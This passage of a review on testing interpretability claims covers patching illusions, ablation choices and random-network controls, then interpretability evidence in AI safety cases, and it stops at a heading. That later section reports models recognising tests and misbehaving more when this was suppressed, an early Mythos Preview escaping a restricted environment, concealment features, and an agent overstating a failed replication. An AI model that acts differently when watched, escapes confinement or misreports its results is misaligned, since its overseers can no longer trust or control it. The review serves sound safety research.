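Patching the whole feed-forward block slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction in it removed nearly half of the preference for that answer. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, although *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that its effect was also larger than that of patching the whole activation. A larger effect than the whole patch is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove that the result is an illusion.

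Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of distributed alignment search, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they showed that the check can also reject h₃, the toy network's genuine signal. Part of the h₃ direction doesn't affect the output, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves 2h₂ + h₃ unchanged. When they removed that part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5.

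That number depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to length one. If it is, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the diagonal, because both directions leave the same remainder. The check therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy example, since rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer swaps the two roles. They argue that GPT-2 is different because such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

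Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the feed-forward direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on factual recall, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only force one particular answer.

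Both groups found evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally reads name order from this feed-forward block, but they disagree about whether the patch's partial success is an illusion or a real but unused ability of the network. In either case, a researcher should compare a learned direction with the whole component, repeat the patch without the disconnected part, and test on examples not used in training.

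### Errors that cancel out

Causal scrubbing swaps all the activations that should be interchangeable according to a hypothesis, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example of a false hypothesis that passes. A program adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another list.

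| Change to the last number | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| From −1 to 1 | 25% | 4 |
| From 1 to −1 | 25% | 0 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Checking each input separately would expose the problem, because the error changed in half of the cases.

Cancellation can only happen in a model that makes mistakes, since swaps cannot improve a perfect answer. The examples are artificial, so we can't tell from them how often cancellation happens in trained networks. In another test, with 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program adds four numbers, the scores matched how wrong each hypothesis was. But scrubbing cannot distinguish two procedures that always give the same output, such as two ways of sorting a list.

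### Finding a fact and changing it

Sometimes a test works properly but researchers read too much into it. Causal tracing looks for the activations that carry a fact. For example, a researcher gives a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the name, which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers:

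tracing effect = P(correct answer, with activations restored) − P(correct answer, with noise only)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict whether editing that layer will change the fact. They tested this on 652 facts that the model GPT-J gets right, using ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward block to make the model give a new answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

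ROME succeeds at almost every layer, which leaves little variation in editing success for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In these tests, layer choice explained less of the variation, 58.5 percent on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing is used to find where activations carry information that can restore the answer, while editing is used to find where a change to the weights can best alter it. If layer 10 adds 5 to the score for "Seattle", an edit that makes layer 6 or layer 15 add 8 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even though neither layer supplied the original fact. Makelov and colleagues add that an edit like ROME's is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway.

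A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and the lack of correlation doesn't refute the tracing results. Someone choosing a layer to edit should compare edits in several layers directly.

### Scores that depend on the procedure

The reported score for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit was 87 percent of the full model's performance. Miller and colleagues varied how they removed the rest of the model. They cut whole heads or only the connections between them, replaced the removed values with averages or with values from other prompts, and made the change at every token or only at those not specified in the circuit. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit typically gave the correct name a larger advantage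 than the full model did.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In this invented example, each number is the score for the correct name minus the score for the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 80% from the averages, or 125% as the average share |

Miller and colleagues found a similar difference for the real circuit. Results also varied widely between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can do well on average and still do badly on many prompts.

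They argue that ablation methods give different results partly because they test different questions. One of their test models is a tiny transformer built from a known program, in which one connection carries only each token's position. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but replacing its value with the one from another prompt doesn't, because positions are the same in every prompt. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task. In the name task, zero ablation also tests whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, while replacing activations with their averages tests only the choice between the two names. Researchers should decide which question they are asking, choose an ablation that tests it, and report results for individual prompts.

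Scores also vary with the sample of prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple guarantee requires

number of tests = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. A margin of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 738 tests. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number in advance. Someone who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good needs a confidence sequence, a set of intervals that remains valid however often anyone looks.

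Asiaee found that using intervals that narrow when results vary little can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. With this method, 102 tests were enough to establish that a 13-head circuit for the name task recovers at least 90 percent of GPT-2's normal behaviour, compared with 1,875 for a simpler method. But Asiaee capped the recovery score at 100 percent, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

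A narrow interval around a score also applies only to the chosen interventions. A simplified version of a digit classifier agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when each retained unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent of the time when that chance was one in two. Asiaee notes that the intervals don't establish that the score measures the mechanism of interest.

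### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. Several principal components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of the sentences, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. One likely reason is that random layers still pass along information about which words a sentence contains. A probe can therefore predict sentiment from BERT's activations without showing that BERT learned anything about it.

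Causal methods can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which circuit discovery produced explanations of random networks, and a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching a network to a simple algorithm can do the same. They attribute these failures to the fact that the data often fit several incompatible explanations. In the wheel example, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the car score perfectly. A researcher can measure the effect of removing A precisely, but that doesn't show that A is the only place where the network detects wheels.

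Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against stated alternatives. The simplest alternative is the same network with random weights. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 random networks put through the same full analysis. In their tests of probes, a comparison with random networks removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

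They rightly call beating a random network a very low bar. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so passing this test doesn't favour one explanation of what training produced over another. To do that, a researcher has to name a rival explanation and find an intervention for which the two predict different outcomes. Papers rarely state what would rule out rival explanations. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

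### A combined test and its cost

Suppose a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, finds three that matter most for some task, and claims that the model relies on them. The table roughly estimates the work needed to check the claim, with 738 prompts for each measurement.

| Test | Error it guards against | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the three heads using averages, then using values from other prompts | An effect of one unnatural replacement value | 1,476 |
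| Ablate 20 random sets of three heads | Damage that any ablation would do | 14,760 |
| Ablate each of the other 141 heads, with and without the three | Missed backups | 208,116 |
| Repeat the original search on 19 untrained networks | Results that the search would find anywhere | 2,019,168 |

Checking the result for each prompt requires no extra runs and reveals effects that cancel out across prompts. If the claim concerns a learned direction instead of whole heads, patching the whole component and patching without the disconnected part add 1,476 runs. Ablating every pair of heads would take about 7.6 million runs, so looking for backup heads only after removing the three main heads requires far less computation.

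The computation is manageable for a small model and short prompts, but it grows quickly with the number of components. Guaranteeing all 282 measurements in the third row at once would raise the number of prompts needed for each from 738 to about 1,870. Intervals like Asiaee's could lower these numbers where results vary little. The search on untrained networks takes the most computation, so researchers could reserve it for claims that came from a large search or a trained direction, where false discoveries are most likely.

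## Counting the outcomes

Tests have supported some claims drawn from visualizations and refuted others, sometimes for the same picture. The table lists 34 such claims with the test used to decide each one. Some claims are about a single network or prompt, while others are about a whole method.

| Picture | Claim | Kind | Deciding test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations of curves | Ten InceptionV1 units respond to curves themselves | Response | Drawn curves with nothing else in the image | Confirmed |
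| The same | One of these units responds to nothing else | Response | Labelling images from its whole activation range | Unresolved |
| The same | The ten units cover every orientation | Response | Rotated curves and SAE features | Revised |
| Top-activating sentences | A BERT neuron detects questions about songs | Response | Sentences from other sources | Refuted |
| GPT-4's labels for top-activating texts | The best labels describe when GPT-2 neurons activate | Response | New sentences | Revised |
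| Attention pattern | A BERT head links objects to their verbs | Response | Grammar annotations and a fixed-distance rule | Confirmed |
| Ring of weekdays | Points between two days represent the time of day | Response | Sentences with clock times, edits along the ring | Refuted |
| Images that activate a unit | A scene classifier needs its waterfall unit for waterfalls | Use | Ablating the unit | Confirmed |
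| Units that respond to one class | Selective units matter more to overall accuracy | Use | Ablating units one at a time | Refuted |
| Image regions that activate units | Tree units produce the trees in generated pictures | Use | Ablating 20 units | Confirmed |
| Heat map on a copyright tag | A classifier recognizes horses by the tag | Use | Removing and adding the tag | Revised |
| Heat map on a tag | A highlighted tag is one the network uses | Use | Planted tags that networks used or ignored | Refuted |
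| Grad-CAM heat map | The network relied on the highlighted pixels | Use | Retraining without them, planted causes | Unresolved |
| Guided backpropagation map | The map shows why the network chose this class | Use | Tiny edits that change the class, random layers | Refuted |
| Activation atlas | A baseball can turn "grey whale" into "great white shark" | Use | Pasting in a baseball | Confirmed |
| Feature visualization of a CLIP unit | Writing "$$$" can turn an answer into "piggy bank" | Use | Writing it on 1,000 photographs | Confirmed |
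| Attention weights on words | The prediction depends on the highlighted word | Use | Shuffling and replacing the weights | Refuted |
| Attention patterns | Translation relies on heads that track position and grammar | Use | Removing heads during training | Confirmed |
| Attention stripe | Induction heads drive most in-context learning | Use | Ablation that spares function-vector heads | Revised |
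| Plot of one neuron's values | A sentiment classifier depends on one neuron | Use | Deleting the neuron and retraining | Refuted |
| GPT-4's labels for top-activating texts | GPT-2 uses the neurons for the labelled concepts | Use | Patching, compared with random neurons | Refuted |
| Top-activating texts | A feature can make Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge | Use | Steering | Confirmed |
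| Ring of weekdays | The model reads the day from its place on the ring | Use | Moving the activation to another day | Confirmed |
| World map | The model uses internal coordinates | Use | Editing cities' activations | Unresolved |
| Grid of words | The model uses the grid to predict the next word | Use | Removing heads and grid dimensions | Unresolved |
| Waves in activations | Modular addition depends on a few frequencies | Use | Removing frequencies | Confirmed |
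| Circles of numbers | The network adds angles | Mechanism | Errors with a single circle, shape of the inputs to neurons | Unresolved |
| Patterns in weights | A network multiplies matrices to combine shuffles | Mechanism | Guarantees computed from the weights | Revised |
| Patterns in neurons | A network combines shuffles by checking cosets | Mechanism | Guarantees computed from the weights | Revised |
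| Circuit diagram | GPT-2 finds a name by eliminating the repeated one | Mechanism | Ablation, sentences that repeat both names | Revised |
| Attention stripe | Induction heads match one token and copy the next | Mechanism | Causal scrubbing on web text | Revised |
| Ring of months | The model adds months by moving around the ring | Mechanism | Patching month questions into sums | Refuted |
| Attribution graph | Claude identifies Texas before answering "Austin" | Mechanism | Replacing Texas features with California features | Confirmed |
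| Visualizations of successive layers | Image networks assemble whole shapes | Mechanism | Conflicting and suppressed textures | Unresolved |

The verdicts add up as follows.

| Kind of claim | Confirmed | Revised | Refuted | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Use | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| Mechanism | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 34 |

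The survival rate depends first on what counts as survival. Counting only confirmed claims gives 11 of 34, or 32 percent. Counting revised claims as well and leaving out unresolved ones gives 19 of 28, or 68 percent.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Eight of the 19 use claims are confirmed, or 42 percent. If these were a random sample of all use claims, Wilson's formula would give a 95 percent confidence interval of

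(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 8/19, n is 19 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 23 to 64 percent. For mechanism claims, with one confirmed out of eight, it runs from 2 to 47 percent. Mechanism claims may well survive less often, since they have more parts that can be wrong, but the table is too small to show it.

### Why the tally is not a survival rate

The claims in the table are also not a random sample. Authors usually test a claim before publishing it and drop it if it fails, which raises the confirmed share. Suppose a researcher tests one hypothesis from each of 100 pictures and publishes the 20 that hold. Readers see the 20 successes and none of the 80 failures. The activation-atlas team did mention its failures but didn't count them.

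Publication bias reverses once a claim is well known. A refutation is then easier to publish than another confirmation, so failures are overrepresented in follow-up papers.

Fame can raise or lower the share of claims counted as surviving. Claims tend to become famous because they passed their first tests, but they then face many more, some of which will wrongly reject true claims. If a true claim faces five independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Obscure claims face fewer tests, so their original results usually stand.

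Several claims can also come from one paper, as three do for the curve detectors. Related claims tend to survive or fail testing together, so the table contains less information than 34 independent claims would, and the intervals above are too narrow. This dependence doesn't consistently raise or lower the share.

Finally, whoever makes the list decides how to divide the claims. Narrow claims survive more easily, so splitting a broad claim into narrow ones tends to raise the share that survives. *Case Studies*, an unsigned web page, grades 13 well-known claims. It rates only two as "validated", places a claim about induction heads just below them, and rates seven as "causally suggestive" and three as "proposed". One of the two validated claims is the explanation of modular addition, which the table above splits into two parts, only one of them confirmed.

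Nobody knows how large these biases are, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the tally suggests.

### Two audits of how papers word their claims

Two groups have examined published claims more systematically, though neither measured how many survive causal testing. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers. For each claim, Claude Opus 4.5 judged which level of Pearl's ladder of causation the method could support and which level the wording implied. For example, a paper that trains a probe has evidence of association, but concluding that the model "encodes" a concept can imply much more.

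Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 percent) could be read as stronger than the method supports. For 12 of these, the only problem was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit", and not counting them as too strong lowers the share to 47 percent. Even that range may be too narrow, because the model that classified the claims produced a share of 41.9 percent when it classified them again with a single fixed prompt. Seven language models all agreed on the strength of the wording for only about a third of the claims. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found 84 percent of the records free of errors.

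Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They measured how a reader might interpret a paper's wording, not whether its findings are true or what its authors meant. In one of their worked examples, the paper's wording is too strong, but several groups have replicated its findings.

They also searched citations, software discussions and forum posts for signs that each claim had been replicated. That search could have produced something closer to a survival rate, but their paper doesn't report one, and the code that tabulates replications is commented out in the analysis script.

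In their first audit, Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers had a section stating the assumptions under which an experiment identifies a cause. One person coded the papers using the abstracts and searches of the main text. None had such a section, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions, and three did so in part.

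For a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from abstracts and publication details. They again recorded no such section, but the ten-paper audit is better evidence on this point because an abstract can't show whether the main text has one. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a measure in place of assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say the results do not estimate how common the problem is.

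### Studies that test many features at once

A survival rate can only be calculated from a known set of claims that includes the failures. Some studies of SAE features provide such a set. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) drew features at random from every layer of several models. They tested whether labels written from each feature's top-activating texts described the feature's effect on the output. For each label, they gave a language model three sets of texts, one written while that feature was turned up and two written while other random features were turned up, and asked it to pick the set that matched the label.

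For about 2,000 features from Gemma 2's residual stream, it chose correctly 49.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33.3 percent. If the judge either recognized the right set or guessed, the share it recognized was

(0.492 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.24

So roughly a quarter of the labels described the feature's effect well enough to be recognized. Because the labels were meant to describe inputs, this is the survival rate of a use claim that readers might infer from them. It provides little evidence about the response claims.

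A second study, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), seems to give a similar rate but measures something else. The researchers trained SAEs on small Pythia models and automatically labelled each feature with the next token most overrepresented where the feature was active. They kept the 600 features with the strongest associations and could test 405 of them. A feature passed if ablating it made the model worse at predicting the token in its label, and significantly more so than at predicting other tokens. Forty-five percent passed, compared with 0.5 percent of control features that were active about as often and as strongly.

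The control result shows that a strong association is informative. But these were the most promising features, so a random sample would probably pass less often. The pass rate also depended on the test. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65 percent passed, and 70 percent passed at least one of the two tests.

Some correct interpretations may fail because of flaws in the test. The researchers checked the test on directions that should strongly affect a token's score. In two of the four settings, ablating these directions often had the wrong effect, so failures there are weak evidence against an interpretation. In the other two, the test detected 90 percent of these directions, and 40 percent of the selected features passed. If real features were as easy to detect as these directions, the corrected share would be 0.40/0.90, or about 44 percent.

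Other studies have denominators that answer different questions:

- *SAEs Are Good for Steering* covers 6,800 randomly chosen Gemma 2 features. About 60 percent had an output score below 0.01, meaning that turning them up barely promoted the tokens their own directions point to. Those tokens come from the weights and not from a person's reading of texts.
- Huang and colleagues tested only top-scoring neuron labels and patched neurons in groups, so their results don't give the share of single labels that pass a causal test.
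- Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, edited features that predict a model's wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Features active on the question or options shifted the scores more than random ones did, but rarely changed the answer, and the direction of the shift varied with the prompt's format and the order of the options. Such features would pass a test based on scores and mostly fail one based on corrected answers.

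In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict tests to six published circuits. The tests require that the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often, that removing the circuit removes all information about how well the model does on the task, and that the circuit contains no unnecessary connections. The two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed every test. Of the four found in trained models, none passed the first test, one passed the second and two passed the third.

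That is 3 passes out of 12, but the first test is very strict, since a circuit that scored even slightly below the full model on every prompt would fail it. Shi and colleagues also found that the four circuits were far better than random parts of the network. The circuits were well known, so the results have the same selection problem as the table of 34 claims.

### A study that would measure survival

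No existing study starts with a random sample of pictures, has people write down what they conclude from each one, and tests every conclusion. One that did could work as follows for the top-activating texts of SAE features in one model:

1. Draw features at random from each layer, including ones that look meaningless. Add texts for random directions and for features from an untrained copy of the model, without telling the readers which are which.
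2. Have at least two people read each list and write separate response, use and mechanism claims, or state that they see no pattern. Report how often they decline, because a method can get a high survival rate by producing few claims.
3. Turn each claim into a specific prediction and register it publicly before running any test.
4. Give every claim of the same kind the same tests. Response claims need new texts from several sources. Use claims need both ablation and steering, with a search for backups. Mechanism claims need an edit for which a named rival explanation predicts a different output.
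5. Publish every result, including tests that failed their own validity checks.

The random directions and the untrained copy show how often people see patterns that training did not produce. Méloux and colleagues recommend the comparison with an untrained copy. They also suggest randomizing only one block of layers, so that the control matches the trained network more closely.

The tests themselves will make mistakes, and the researchers can correct for this if they include some claims known to be true and some known to be false:

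survival rate = (share that passed − false-pass rate) / (detection rate − false-pass rate)

If 45 percent of all claims pass the tests, and 5 percent of false claims and 90 percent of true ones pass, the estimated share of claims that are true is (0.45 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 47 percent.

A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

independent claims of each kind. Features are often related, though. The 405 features in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* would have given a margin of about 5 points if they had been independent. Because many shared the same token, the published interval runs from 29 to 58 percent, which is about as wide as 45 independent features would give. A good sample therefore needs many different concepts as well as many features. Researchers who want to stop early once the result is clear would need intervals like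 Asiaee's, which stay valid under repeated checking.

Such a study is practical. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports preregistered analyses of explanations for 400 neurons and lists the analyses its authors added later. AI agents could run many of the tests. *Mechanist* (2026) has AI systems reproduce claims from 16 interpretability papers and evaluates whether they ran real interventions and reported results their experiments support.

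People would still have to check the agents' work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an evaluation of 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents, found that code often failed to run. In one replication of GPT-2's name circuit, the written conclusion was that the evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, though its measured performance was −4.2 percent. An agent can also reproduce a famous result by remembering it from training, which is another reason to use newly sampled features.

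The resulting rate would apply only to one kind of picture, one model and readers with similar training. Researchers would need to repeat the study with feature visualizations, attention patterns and circuit diagrams to learn which produces the most reliable hypotheses.

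## What interpretability evidence should show in a safety case

Nobody knows how often interpretations survive causal testing, so a developer cannot assume that any particular one is right. Anyone who cites an interpretability finding in a safety case has to show why it supports the specific claim at issue.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement, either true or false, such as "this model will not sabotage its developer's research". Evidence establishes a fact, for example that the model sabotaged nothing in 1,000 tests. An argument is the reasoning by which the evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to include a reason to think that behaviour in the tests predicts behaviour in use.

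Engineers developed safety cases for systems they design to a specification, such as aircraft and nuclear plants. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and they often have no agreed right answer to judge its behaviour against. A supplier may also update the model after its assessment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence that an AI safety case can draw on. The others include test results and data from real use.

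In a safety case, interpretability evidence could reveal a problem, such as a hidden rule that makes the model write insecure code for certain users. It could also support a claim that a harmful tendency is absent, or explain a behavioural result, for instance by showing whether a model behaved well in a test because it recognized the test.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Let *p* be the chance, before an audit, that a model has some harmful tendency. Let *d* be the chance that the audit finds the tendency if it exists, and *f* the chance that it reports one that does not exist. Then

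chance of the tendency after a finding = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

chance of the tendency after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table uses invented numbers and a starting chance of 10 percent.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance after a finding | Chance after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 99% | 1.1% |
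| 45% | 0.1% | 98% | 5.8% |

Controls and causal tests reduce false alarms. When false alarms are rare, a finding is convincing even if the audit misses more than half of all problems, so one confirmed mechanism can prove that a problem exists. Reducing false alarms barely strengthens the evidence from an audit that finds no problems, because that evidence depends on the share of real problems the audit can detect.

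An audit's detection rate is hard to estimate because it has to cover mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Suppose an audit finds 90 percent of the mechanisms its tools can represent, but half of the ways a model could be harmful involve mechanisms they cannot represent. The overall detection rate is then 45 percent, and if the chance of a problem was 10 percent before the audit, a clean result lowers it only to about 6 percent. An ablation that has no effect is also weak evidence that a component plays no role, since backup components may compensate for its removal.

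### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic has reported evidence from inside its models in several system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, test results and risks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Features related to evaluations became more active during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these features were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

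When Anthropic then suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of recent arguments about interpretability, reports that subtracting an evaluation-awareness direction raised a misalignment score from 0 to 8 percent. The experiment gives a reason to distrust the score of zero, but it does not show that Sonnet 4.5 was secretly misaligned, since the edited model was still, as Transformer notes, at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

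The cause of the increase is less certain. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions that one of the features concerned "AI safety". Suppressing it could make the model less aware of the test, or make it give less weight to safety in any situation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to make the same edit in scenarios that the model does not take for tests, and also make equally large edits in unrelated directions.

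Researchers also examined misbehaviour they had already observed in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as its most capable model at the time. In one incident, an early version escaped a restricted environment and publicized how it had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active during some of the misbehaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, explains that the team used gradients to select features that mattered causally. This is better than selecting them by activation alone, but a gradient only estimates the effect of a small edit.

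In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how researchers also tested whether suppressing Mythos Preview's representations of being evaluated changed its behaviour. This tests a use claim, whereas the activity of a "concealment" feature during an incident supports only a response claim. The incident had already revealed the problem, so the feature's activity added only a possible explanation.

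The wording of a safety claim can go beyond the interpretability evidence for it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) says that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking reckless or destructive actions. A feature for rule-breaking that is active during such an action would show that the model represents the action as a violation. To show that this representation affects what the model does next, researchers would have to change it and observe a different choice.

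Anthropic's system card for another 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.7, describes a more routine kind of monitoring. Researchers chose concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and distress, and built features for them from pairs of contrasting texts. This is a reasonable way to look for known problems, but it cannot rule out problems that are not on the list.

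### Risk reports and METR's review

A risk report comes closer to a full safety case than a system card does. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models acting on harmful goals of their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the report, and both agreed with the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

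Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
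- The training that the new models actually received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment of the new models makes it unlikely.

None of the four arguments uses the words "very unlikely". The overall claim needs them to reinforce one another, which they do only if they don't share a blind spot. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them. If it assessed those models with similar tools, misalignment that the tools cannot detect would weaken both the argument from experience and the argument from the new assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

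In METR's October assessment of these claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted the detection rate discussed above, since they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their criticism covers the whole case rather than interpretability specifically, but it applies to any internal evidence that misalignment is absent.

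Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could look for gaps in its argument but could not repeat an ablation or try another control. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can check a company's evidence only after the company has said precisely what the evidence is supposed to show.

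### Audits with planted objectives

Researchers can measure detection with a blind audit, in which they plant a hidden objective in a model and people who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which did not have access to the weights or the training data, failed.

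The exercise shows that a team with good access can find a planted objective. It does not provide a detection rate for a safety case, because four teams looked for a single objective and knew there was something to find. The successful teams combined several methods, so their success does not show how much the SAEs contributed. Real problems may also be harder to find than the planted objective, just as they may be harder to find than the triggers planted in an image classifier.

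A useful exercise would give auditors a mix of clean models and models with many kinds of planted tendencies. The clean models are needed to estimate a false-alarm rate. Some teams would get only behavioural tools, and comparing their results with those of the other teams would show what access to the internals adds.

### Rules for stating a causal claim

Several groups have proposed standards for the evidence itself. Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to follow five rules:

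1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions behind it, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what remains of the conclusion if the important assumptions fail.

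If a safety case relied on GPT-2's name circuit, its list of assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway GPT-2 uses to identify the indirect object. Listing assumptions this way follows econometrics, where researchers still argue about causes but are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal estimate.

Lin and Liu answer three objections. They tell people who regard interpretability as engineering that the rules apply only when a paper uses causal language. They tell those who think formal rules are premature that the experiments already depend on assumptions, whether or not anyone writes them down. They accept that the new sections could turn into boilerplate and want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests have real content. This danger is serious for a safety case because a company has more reason than an academic to write a section that merely looks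 thorough.

Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist that an author can complete in a few minutes. The author writes down exactly what the experiment measured, which level of Pearl's ladder the method reaches, and which level the claim needs. If the claim needs a higher level, the author has to run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. The author also lists the alternatives not ruled out, the conditions varied to test robustness, and the models and tasks the result applies to. Joshi and colleagues cite as good practice a paper on probes that monitor a model in production. It reports where the probes work and where they fail to generalize, without claiming that the model "encodes" anything.

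Neither proposal sets a minimum strength of evidence, so a paper can disclose every assumption and still have a weak case. Disclosure does let a reviewer see which assumption to challenge.

### A standard from self-driving cars

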